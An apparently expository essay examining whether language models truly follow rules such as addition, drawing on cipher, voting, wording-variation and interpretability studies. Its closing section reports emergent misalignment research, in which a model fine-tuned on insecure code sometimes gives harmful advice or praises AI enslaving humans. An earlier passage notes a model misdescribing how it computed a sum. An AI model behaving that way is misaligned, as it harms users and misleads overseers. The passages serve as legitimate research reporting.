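Meyerson and colleagues say the error rate for shorter replies is on the order of one in a thousand. With p = 0.999, the formula gives the following results.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance of a perfect run |
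|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | about 10^−456 |
| 2 votes | about 1 in a million | 0.35 |
| 3 votes | about 1 in a billion | 0.999 |

The run contained no errors, as expected from the formula. But the formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that the model favours no particular wrong answer on any step. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and it got no step wrong both times. If each run contained about ten errors, it is unlikely that more than a quarter of them were tied to particular steps. In the full run, though, when the system accepted long or badly formatted replies, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding those replies removed some of the excess.

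Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The correct move was to take disk 2 from the last peg. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of that peg, for the top disk and so moved disk 13 onto it. Two of these replies chose the same illegal move but described the resulting positions differently, so the system counted them as votes for different candidates. Counting them together would have made the vote closer.

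Those replies could reflect a faulty procedure, such as reading the first number in a list as the top disk when it is the bottom one. In the same replies, however, the model correctly identified the top disk on the first peg. It may have misread one peg by accident, but it had just been told that the smallest disk had moved to the first peg, so it could have identified the top disk there without reading the list. Using the same arrangement on other pegs would help decide between these explanations.

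The perfect run does not rule out a mixture of rules either. Each call starts afresh, so if the model followed a different strategy in one call out of a thousand, the other votes would override it just as they would override a slip. At least under this prompt and with suspect replies discarded, the run does rule out any step at which the model strongly favoured a wrong move.

It is less clear whether the vote, the prompt or the model should get credit for following the rule. The vote doesn't contain the strategy or check moves against it. With the model that answers 28 to 19 + 19, the same procedure would return 28 more than 99.99% of the time. Voting therefore makes the model's most likely answer more consistent, whether or not it is correct. The standard of correctness comes from the prompt, which states what to do in each position. That needn't count against the model, since a person who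 follows written instructions is following a rule even if she didn't invent it. Given those instructions, the model produced the right move far more often than any wrong one in nearly every position.

However, it was the whole system that executed a million steps without error. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the model alone would make its first mistake after about a thousand moves on average, even with fresh calls. Meyerson and colleagues note that when the leading models of 2025 had to write out the whole solution in one text, they rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks (63 moves at most). If the model's errors are slips, it can be compared to an accountant who follows the rules of arithmetic and checks every total three times to remove her slips. But the vote would have removed occasional uses of a rival rule just as well, so the system's success doesn't show that the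 errors were slips.

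## Changing what the rule says should not matter

The factors that make an error more or less likely are also evidence about whether it is a slip. A rule specifies which features of a question determine the answer. For addition, these are the digits and their places, so the total of 68 and 57 is the same whether the numbers count apples or euros, whichever number comes first, and however often people have written "125". If changing one of these irrelevant features changes how often the model wrongly answers 115, something besides addition is affecting its answer.

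The number of steps is a special case. The rule for addition is the same for long and short sums, but each step is another chance to make a mistake, so longer sums are more likely to come out wrong. Errors fit a noisy execution of the rule if they become more frequent with the number of steps and depend on nothing else, but not if they also depend on whether the correct answer is familiar.

It is hard to test this with ordinary sums, because short sums are both easier and more common in text than long ones. An investigator can separate difficulty from familiarity by using a simple code instead.

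### Four ways to decode a shift cipher

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and the reader decodes it by moving each letter back three places. The rule depends only on the letters and the size of the shift, so it works the same way for nonsense as for words, and for a shift of 13 as for any other.

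Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, chose this task because the shift that is by far the most common in online text, 13, is also the hardest. It is common because people on internet forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. It is the hardest because it takes the most steps per letter. A shift of n can be undone by going back n places or forward 26 − n places, so it needs only the smaller of those two numbers, which is largest when n is 13.

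They considered four ways in which a model might produce its answers, each with a different pattern of accuracy.

| Way of decoding | Effect of the shift | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact use of the rule | None, because every answer is right | None |
| Noisy use of the rule | Accuracy falls up to 13, then recovers towards 25 | None |
| Memory of familiar shifts | Accuracy is much higher at 13 | None |
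| Reliance on likely answers | None | Common words come out right more often than nonsense |

To illustrate noisy use, suppose a model makes each one-place step correctly with probability 0.99. It would then decode a seven-letter word correctly 81% of the time at a shift of 3, 43% at 12, 40% at 13 and 93% at 25. A spike in accuracy at 13 would therefore be hard to explain by noise alone. A model could also combine several of these ways of decoding.

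The test strings had seven letters and exactly two tokens each. Prabhakar and colleagues sorted them into five groups by the probability GPT-2 assigned them. The most probable group contained words such as "mariner" and "shrines", and the least probable contained strings such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 decoded 100 strings from each group at all 25 shifts, for a total of 12,500 cases. The researchers prompted it to write out one decoded letter at a time before giving the whole word.

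They then fitted a logistic regression to the results, where p is the probability of a correct answer and n is the shift:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × (log-probability of the coded text) + b₂ × (log-probability of the answer) + b₃ × (frequency of the shift in text) + b₄ × n + b₅ × min(n, 26 − n)

Noisy use of the rule should make b₅ negative, memory of familiar shifts should make b₃ positive, and reliance on likely answers should make b₂ positive. The term with b₄ allows for a model that only moves letters backwards. Because all the terms are in one equation, b₂ estimates the effect of a likely answer among strings with the same shift. Every predictor except the probability of the coded text had a statistically significant effect, with p-values below 10^−15. The p-values are this small partly because there are so many cases, and the same strings recur at every shift, so the accuracies are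 more informative.

### What GPT-4 got wrong

At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable strings and 26% of the least probable. At a shift of 4, it decoded 53% and 8%. Accuracy generally fell as the shift rose to 12 and recovered towards 25, with a spike at 13. The study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so these results are dated, but Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

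GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers, in which it had to subtract the shift from each number in a list and wrap around at 26. The prompt for that task included a formula, which might have helped. When Prabhakar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a similar formula for letters, along with a table for converting letters to numbers, its accuracy improved but still spiked at a shift of 13. An inability to do the arithmetic therefore can't explain the pattern.

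GPT-4's written working shows where the probability of the answer affected the result. The table gives the number of strings, out of 100, for which GPT-4 wrote every letter correctly and the number for which its final answer was correct.

| Shift and type of string | Every written letter correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4, most probable | 26 | 53 |
| 4, least probable | 21 | 8 |
| 13, most probable | 16 | 70 |
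| 13, least probable | 16 | 26 |

In its working, GPT-4 wrote the right letters about as often for nonsense as for common words. The large differences arose when it combined the letters into an answer, which requires only copying. If its working gave S, T, A and Z, it might answer STAY. Such changes often corrected mistakes when the answer was a common word, but often introduced them when it was nonsense. At a shift of 4, 14 of the 21 attempts with correct working for nonsense ended in a wrong answer. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 also got 19 of the least probable strings right despite faulty working. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it had memorized how to decode this shift directly and could fall back on that.

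Someone who distrusted her own working could reasonably change STAZ to STAY. Suppose that each letter has a 10% chance of being wrong, spread evenly over the other 25 letters, and that STAY is 10,000 times as common a message as STAZ. If her working reads STAZ, the message is then about 44 times as likely to be STAY as STAZ. If each letter were wrong only once in 10,000 times, STAZ would instead be about 25 times as likely as STAY. A preference for likely words should therefore matter less as a model's individual steps become more reliable. Such a preference still departs from the rule, because the cipher gives no extra weight to common words.

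Prabhakar and colleagues ran these tests at temperature 0, so random sampling didn't cause the errors. Any noise arose earlier, in the computation that produced the probabilities. Some of the errors also followed a pattern. With a shift of 20, A becomes U, and a reader can recover A by going back 20 places or forward 6. GPT-4 sometimes went back 6, to O. For shifts from 20 to 23, its decoded letters clustered at both the right answer and the one this mistake would produce, which looks more like a confusion between two procedures than a random slip.

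They also report that accuracy at a shift of 13 was higher at temperature 0 (30.0%) than at temperature 1 (0.33%). If the second figure is a proportion misprinted as a percentage, accuracy at temperature 1 was 33%, and temperature made almost no difference.

Prabhakar and colleagues also corrupted the worked example in the prompt, either by replacing its decoded letters with random ones or by using a shift of 14 when the prompt described a shift of 13. GPT-4 did about as well as before. We would expect this if it followed the described shift and used the example only for its format. But the prompts they print describe a shift of 13, so a model that had memorized that shift would also have been unaffected.

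These results count against the view that GPT-4 applied the rule exactly, and against the view that it applied the rule with noise and did nothing else. They don't show that GPT-4 had no rule for decoding, because it did far better at rarely used shifts than memory would allow. The regression results are consistent with a model that works through the steps unreliably and is then biased towards familiar answers.

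### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

These tests are based on *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), in which R. Thomas McCoy, Griffiths and others argued that language models keep traces of next-word prediction even in tasks where the likelihood of the text is irrelevant. Their cipher experiments varied the probability of the answer and the familiarity of the task, and Prabhakar and colleagues also varied the number of steps. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate when the answer was likely or the task was familiar, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases. That fits the calculation for STAY and STAZ, in which better steps reduce the bias toward a likely answer but don't remove it.

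Newer studies of reasoning models have changed a different irrelevant feature, the wording of the question. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a rule of probability called the law of total probability:

P(X) = sum over all z of P(z) × P(X | z)

In one item, X is the event that a textile plant closes, and z is whether a newspaper that reported on it is careful or careless. Given the records in the prompt, the newspaper is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability that it closes is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call. If a model follows the rule, its direct answer for the overall probability should match the one calculated from its other answers.

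Some questions came in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the gap between the direct and calculated answers is +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 under the three wordings, it averages zero, and the model is unstable but has no lasting inconsistency. If it is +0.3 every time, rewording won't remove it. Potash estimated the lasting part by averaging each question's gap over the wordings, squaring the result, and subtracting the share that instability would leave behind:

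(lasting gap)² = average of (mean gap)² − (variance between wordings) / 3

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds. The lasting part was 0.28 for Gemini (95% interval 0.10 to 0.40) and 0.11 for GLM, whose interval included zero. The lasting part can exceed the average gap because the two figures come from different sets of questions and squaring gives large gaps more weight. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12, both less than two percentage points. All seven models were almost exactly consistent when the problem was simple and the prompt stated every number.

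When Potash compared the three wordings of the same question, the wording that led to longer reasoning did not produce more or less consistent answers. However, the estimates of lasting inconsistency rest on only 83 cases. Each model also answered each wording only once, so the apparent effect of wording includes any variation that would have appeared if the same wording had been repeated.

### Separating wording from repetition

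In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) varied the wording of questions and also repeated each wording. The study put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, using about 1.35 million calls at temperature 1. In one part, the models rated how acceptable an action was on scales that differed in length, direction and vocabulary. In the median configuration, repetition accounted for 9.8% of the variance between forms of the question, and the form itself for the rest. Asking only one form many times would therefore have given a precise result for that form but missed most of the variation.

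Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer to check against, but a model can still contradict itself. Someone who answers "no" when asked whether she approves of an action should normally answer "yes" when asked whether she opposes it. Huang measured the pull of the answer word as

pull = P(endorses the action when "yes" means endorsing it) − P(endorses it when "no" means endorsing it)

A model that always says "no" never endorses the action when asked whether it approves, and always endorses it when asked whether it opposes. Its pull is 0 − 1, or −1. With "yes" printed before "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an average pull of −0.91, although some of the planned data for this setup were unusable. By reversing the printed order, Huang split this into a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last. With "no" printed first, the two would partly cancel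 and leave −0.49.

A model can pass one test of this kind and fail another. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had an average of only −0.08 without reasoning, but it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B and balanced their order. That preference may be specific to the question's wording, because it fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, with intervals that included zero, when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of exchanging "approve" for "oppose". Reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's average closer to zero by 0.70 but left Luna's almost unchanged.

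Wording also has less effect when a model already strongly prefers one answer. Huang describes the two forms of a question by

P(endorses) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is how strongly the model leans toward one answer to the dilemma, m is the influence of the wording, and s sets how gradually the answer's probability changes as θ changes. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. When θ is 0, the two wordings give that answer probabilities of 73% and 27%. When θ is 1, they give 99.8% and 98.2%, even though m is the same. Rewording 2 + 2 could therefore leave a model's answers unchanged even if the same rewording would change many of its answers to harder sums.

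### Describing a rule and merely showing its materials

A change of wording should matter when it changes the rule. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented languages to find out whether models follow a description of a language or just repeat unusual material from the prompt.

Zimmerman and colleagues tested three prompts. The first asked for an ordinary English story of about 20 sentences. The second listed pairs of letters that are rare in English and also asked for an ordinary English story. The third presented the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. None of the prompts included an example of the finished text. If exposure to the list alone determined the output, the last two prompts should have produced similar numbers of rare pairs. The researchers collected 50 stories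 per prompt from each model at temperature 0.7 and removed text that wasn't part of the story. The table gives the median percentage of the remaining letter pairs that came from the list.

| Model | No list | List shown, English requested | List described as a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OLMo | 0 | 0.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen with reasoning | 0 | 2.1 | 62.9 |

The instruction had a far larger effect than the list, but the list still had some effect when the model was supposed to ignore it. A figure below 100% in the last column doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake, because the letters where two building blocks meet may form a pair that isn't on the list.

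A base version of Llama didn't use the pairs significantly more when the prompt described them as a language. This is weak evidence that training to follow instructions matters, since the models differ in many other ways. Zimmerman and colleagues planned three versions of the prompt for the runs with the list and ordinary English, but a copying error gave two thirds of those runs an identical prompt. The error is unlikely to explain a difference of more than fifty percentage points. They conclude that models can act on the content of a description, but don't claim that models understand it as people do. The experiment supports this conclusion for whole stories, but it doesn't test whether a model applies a described rule correctly in each case.

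### Sums longer than the training sums

Addition applies to numbers of any length. Barman and colleagues tested whether models that had learned to add short numbers could also add longer ones. They fine-tuned models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on addition, in most runs using 50,000 sums of numbers with up to n digits. They then gave the models 2,000 new sums in each of three ranges and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

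Some versions included extra aids. One added information about each number's value to its tokens and trained the network to track features such as carries. Another labelled each digit with its column. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Help | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | None | 94.67 | 15.85 | 0.00 |
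| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | None | 94.44 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | None | 98.60 | 13.60 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | None | 76.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Number values | 98.50 | 73.40 | 10.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Column labels | 91.80 | 72.85 | 34.20 |

Independent slips would have lowered accuracy much more gradually. If Llama's 94% reflected a constant error rate per column, it should have got roughly 87% to 94% of the longer sums right, depending on how the lengths in its training range were spread, but it got almost none. Each model's accuracy also broke down just past its own training range, whether that ended at 6 digits or at 30. The breakdown therefore depends on which lengths a model was trained on, which is irrelevant to the rule for addition.

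Barman and colleagues argue that a model with the rule should extend it to longer numbers, or at worst decline gradually because of limits on memory and precision. They reasonably take the collapse as a sign that the models learned patterns tied to the training lengths, but a collapse doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the rule. A pupil who can add may fail on a 30-digit sum if she can't tell which digits belong in the same column. Column labels gave Qwen no information about carrying, yet they raised its accuracy on the longest sums from 0% to 34%, so much of the failure must have come from locating the digits. Barman and colleagues accept that their test combines reading long numbers with adding them. Asking the models to copy long numbers, or to pick out the digits in a given column, would help to separate the two.

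A gradual decline in accuracy doesn't prove that a model follows a rule either. In another experiment, Barman and colleagues wrote out a procedure for adding one column at a time and asked models to record every step. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. If its errors were independent, 90% accuracy at five digits would lead to 0.9^7, or about 48%, at 35. Its accuracy fell somewhat more than that but didn't collapse, so the model appears to have followed the procedure with some random errors.

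The recorded steps don't support that. Qwen removed the last digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but its carries were right in only 49.4% of steps, about the same as if it had always given one value. For 55900 + 40560, it added a zero to the result at every step and finished with a record that implied 100000, but then gave the correct total, 96460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched its own record, so the totals weren't produced by the procedure it recorded.

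Word problems gave clearer evidence of a limit on execution. Barman and colleagues asked models to turn a problem into a formula and then apply the formula to new quantities. If someone collects *a* eggs, uses *b* and *c* of them, and sells the rest at *d* dollars each, her income is (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*, however large the numbers are. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems and, with ordinary quantities, calculated 181 of those correctly. When the largest quantity had 13 digits, it again found the right formula for 191 problems but calculated only 90 correctly. Larger numbers require more steps, so this decline is compatible with the model having the right formula and executing it badly. These experiments used models without reasoning, so they don't show how far a current reasoning model could extend the same rules.

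### Testing the answer 115

An investigator applying the method to 68 + 57 first lists features that are irrelevant to the rule for addition, such as the order of the numbers, the phrasing of the question, the objects being counted and how often the total appears in text. She then changes one feature at a time, keeping the number and difficulty of the carries as similar as she can. Before running the test, she writes down which results would count against the claim that the model follows a rule with occasional slips. Otherwise she could explain away any failure afterwards as interference.

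| Change to 68 + 57 | Expected from addition with independent slips | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 57 + 68 | 115 stays at about 8% | 115 becomes much more or less common |
| "Add 68 and 57" | 115 stays at about 8% | 115 becomes much more or less common |
| 69 + 58, whose total of 127 is probably rarer in text | 117 at about 8% | Errors rise across many such pairs as totals become rarer |
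| 268 + 157, which has two carries | A dropped carry in about 15% of answers | Sums with two carries go wrong no more often than sums with one, or accuracy collapses |

She also needs to know how much the results vary by chance. If the true rate of 115 is 8% for both wordings and she samples each 1,000 times, the two measured rates will differ by less than about 2.4 percentage points in roughly 95% of comparisons. A single difference of 2 points is therefore no evidence of an effect. If she compares many wordings, she should expect a few larger differences by chance. For a one-token answer, she can avoid sampling noise by reading the probabilities directly.

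Even then she has to decide how large a difference matters, since hardly any rewording will leave every probability the same. She could reasonably compare the effect of rewording with the effect of an extra carry. If adding a carry raises the error rate from 8% to 15% and rewording the question raises it from 8% to 8.5%, the model's errors depend mostly on the work that addition requires. If rewording raises it to 30%, she has to explain why the wording has such an effect before she can call 115 a slip.

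## Looking inside the network for one rule or several

Tests of behaviour can narrow down the sources of the answer 115, but networks that work differently inside may still pass and fail the same tests. Perhaps the model's rule is therefore the procedure that produces its distribution and its most probable answer, rather than either of those outputs. On this view, a network that sometimes loses a carry follows one rule and a network that alternates between ordinary and carry-free addition follows two, even if both give 115 a probability of 0.08. Temperature would not affect which rule a network follows, because the decoder applies it only after the procedure has produced its scores.

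### Testing a claimed mechanism

As a network processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. To test whether a network keeps track of carries, an investigator could train a second program, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether a sum has a carry. But a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses this information. Millière and Buckner compare it to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but that wouldn't mean the pond represented the word.

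A better test is to change the activations and see whether the output changes as the claimed mechanism predicts. Suppose the investigator thinks a certain group of activations signals a carry from the units column. She runs the network on 61 + 52, which has no such carry, and copies those activations into its run on 68 + 57. If she is right, the most probable answer should change from 125 to 115. If it changes to an unrelated number such as 438, she may only have disrupted the computation. Researchers also set activations to zero or to their average (ablation), or push them in a chosen direction (steering).

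A test in which nothing changes is harder to interpret. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how the small model GPT-2 completes a sentence about John and Mary that ends with "John gave a drink to". Certain components copy "Mary" into the answer, but if researchers suppress one of them, others in later layers compensate. A component can therefore contribute to an answer even if suppressing it doesn't change the answer.

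### Addition on a circle

The most complete account of how a network does arithmetic comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113, where totals wrap around at 113, so the answer to 68 + 57 is 125 − 113, or 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

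The network treats each number as an angle on a circle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113, so that the number a becomes the angle wa. The network combines the sines and cosines of the two input angles to get those of their sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then scores each possible answer c with the identity

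cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score. With one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well. The network studied in most detail added the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives the scores for 68 + 57, assuming all five frequencies have equal weight, which is only roughly true of the real network. The answer 2 corresponds to 115.

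| Answer | Score from frequency 14 alone | Total score from all five |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.069 | −0.81 |

Nanda and colleagues found several kinds of evidence that the network uses this method. Its weights and activations repeated at regular intervals, as the method requires. Five cosine terms explained 95% of the variation in its logits, and 433 of its 512 neurons closely matched formulas built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network clearly worse. When the researchers removed the ten directions in its activations that carry the five sines and five cosines, its average training penalty rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

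Removing everything except the five frequencies improved the network, reducing its average penalty from 2.4 × 10^−7 to 0.72 × 10^−7. Penalties this small are almost equal to the average probability on wrong answers, so about 70% of that probability disappeared along with the activity outside the trigonometric method. This is close to what we would expect if the errors were slips, caused by a little outside interference with a correct procedure. The remaining 30% is also unsurprising, since the softmax never gives a wrong answer a probability of zero.

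Earlier in training, the interference was much greater. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a network can fit its training sums perfectly either by memorizing them or by learning the shared operation. Nanda and colleagues tracked the change from memorizing to learning the operation by removing the five frequencies and checking the network's answers to its training sums. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them made those answers increasingly worse, so the network was relying more on the trigonometric method. Yet it still did badly on unseen sums. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorized method in this period as "noise" that interfered with the general one. The noise faded as training continued to penalize large weights.

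Both methods in this halfway network contributed to the scores for every answer, whereas a mixture uses one rule at a time. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats memorizing and general circuits as two families within one network, where a circuit is a set of connected components that carries out a task. A wrong answer could come from the other method, which was always active and sometimes outweighed the general one.

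### Different methods for the same sums

Other networks learned to add modulo a number in a different way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the Clock and reports that similar networks often learned another, the Pizza, sometimes in several imperfect copies at once. The Pizza method starts by adding the two points on the circle as if they were arrows:

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a + b)/2) × cos(w(a − b)/2)

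The last factor depends on the difference between the numbers, which is irrelevant to their total. For example, 68 + 57 and 34 + 91 both equal 125, but at frequency 1 the last factor has a size of about 0.95 for the first pair and 0.01 for the second. With only this frequency, the network would have almost no signal for the second pair, so it needs other frequencies too.

Researchers can tell the methods apart by checking how much the score of the correct answer still varies when the difference between the numbers stays fixed. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) cites earlier results in which this variation, as a share of the total, was 0.85 for a Clock network and 0.17 for a Pizza network. It also warns against relying on how well a formula fits, because the Clock's formulas explained 81% of the variation in artificial data that followed the Pizza method.

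It is less clear whether these are two procedures or two versions of one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) shows that the Pizza's internal arrangement is a flattened projection of another arrangement that networks learn for this task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the known methods for modular addition as approximate forms of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) credits that paper with bringing all the known methods under one scheme. Someone who identifies the rule with the procedure therefore has to decide how much detail counts, because two networks that always agree have the same rule if their procedures are described in broad outline but may have different rules if they are described in fine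 detail.

### Adding in parts

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else, and their methods seem less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for good performance. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as an even first number. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

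To test this, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on the problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and usually fell less on other problems. They also switched off neurons from several patterns that fit the same problem. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The answer therefore depended on many small contributions, none of which was enough alone.

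Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more neurons implementing relevant heuristics, on average, than those it got right, but these neurons raised the correct answer's score less. An error in such a model can therefore come from several contributions that are each a little too weak, rather than from a failed step such as a forgotten carry.

In a 2025 study on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly splits addition between separate paths. They trained a second network to imitate Haiku's computation using units that each tend to respond to one recognizable thing. Its average error in reproducing Haiku's internal activity was about 22%, so they also checked their conclusions by altering Haiku itself. For 36 + 59, one path produced an estimate near 92, another used the 6 and the 9 to produce a final digit of 5, and the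 two results combined to give 95.

When the researchers reversed the signal for the final 6, Haiku's answer changed to 98. The answer still began with 9 but ended in 8, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, reversing the signal for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91. The results support the claim that separate paths handle the size and the last digit, but not a simple account of what happens when one path loses its input.

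If a model used this method for 68 + 57, it could answer 115 without forgetting a carry. The last-digit path would give 5, and the nearest number ending in 5 would be 125 if the rough estimate were 123, but 115 if it were 119. The wrong answer would look like a dropped carry, but its cause would be the low estimate. The model's own explanation wouldn't reveal that cause. A companion study on the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that Haiku, when asked how it got 95, described the method taught in school: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

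A newer study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found something closer to a single mechanism for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked "What month is six months after August?", the model turned August into 8, added 6 to get 14, and converted 14 to February. The researchers had expected it to move around a circle of twelve months. The same 28 neurons in one layer took part in adding ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Groups of these neurons tracked the sum's remainder after division by different numbers, such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. Dividing 9, 14 or 19 by 5 leaves the same remainder, but dividing by 10 or 20 distinguishes 14 from the other two.

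Feucht and colleagues then copied activity from the model's run on a month question into its run on an ordinary sum, to see which number it had computed for the month question. When the model had answered the month question wrongly, the copied activity still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. For "twenty months after October", the model had computed 30 but failed to convert it to June. In those 63% of cases, the activations show that the model added correctly and then made a mistake in the conversion, although its output alone would have suggested that it couldn't do the addition.

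The 28 neurons also make it hard to distinguish a bag of heuristics from a procedure. A group that tracks whether a total is odd or even looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics when considered alone, but like part of a method for representing whole numbers when considered with the other groups. The two studies used closely related models and may partly describe the same kind of mechanism at different levels of detail.

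### Whether a set of heuristics can follow a rule

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models they studied have neither a robust algorithm nor a memorized table. This supports the view that such models agree with addition without following it. Addition applies one operation to every pair of numbers, whereas each heuristic in a bag of heuristics covers only some pairs, and nothing in it ensures that the others cover the rest. If the model gets 226 − 68 right, that may be because enough heuristics happened to raise the probability of 158. A critic can compare this with a crowd whose guesses average out to the right weight of an ox, even though nobody weighed it.

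But some partial methods fit together too well to be a coincidence. Only one number ending in 5 is less than five away from 92. So if the rough path were always less than five away from the total and the last-digit path were always right, Haiku's method would give the correct sum every time. Each path would use a fact about addition, and the two facts together would determine the answer. A pupil doing schoolbook addition also divides the work, since she recalls 8 + 7 from a memorized table and handles the carry separately, and she still counts as following a rule.

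Haiku also uses its addition units in text that contains no written sum, which a table of memorized sums would not explain. The unit for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the end of an astronomical measurement and when it predicted the year of an academic journal from its volume number. When the researchers replaced this unit's signal with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

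Queloz and Beckmann call circuitry sound, to a degree and for a certain range of tasks, if its internal states correspond non-accidentally to the structure of the subject matter and its steps use this correspondence. They think a group of partial methods can meet this standard, so it doesn't require a single mechanism. The sound circuitry must also be in use and control the output, because a cruder circuit can outweigh it.

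This is a better test than counting mechanisms. The critic is right that something must explain why a model gets new cases right, and a collection of patterns tied to particular ranges may not. But that depends on how the patterns combine and how far they extend, and a single circuit can also fail on new cases. The evidence about the bag of heuristics also has limits. Nikankin and colleagues defined the patterns by eye, so they may have missed a structure connecting the patterns. They studied models that treat numbers up to about three digits as single tokens, and they note that models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

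### Models that misbehave part of the time

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, for example giving harmful advice or praising the enslavement of humans by AI. Most of its other answers were ordinary. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on a narrow, harmful task causes misaligned behavior on unrelated tasks.

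The misalignment appears only part of the time, which raises the same question as 115. The model may have one character that occasionally fails, or two characters that compete. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) supports the second explanation. It identified an internal feature of GPT-4o that was most active on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening the feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them.

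*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar test on Llama-3.3-70B after it was trained on risky financial advice. The researchers extracted a direction for honesty from the model before this training, then used two methods to push the misaligned model along it.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score |
|---|---|---|
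| Before the financial training | 0.0% | 98.7 |
| After it | 40.7% | 45.2 |
| After it, steered by the first method | 24.2% | 60.9 |
| After it, steered by the second method | 20.8% | 60.6 |

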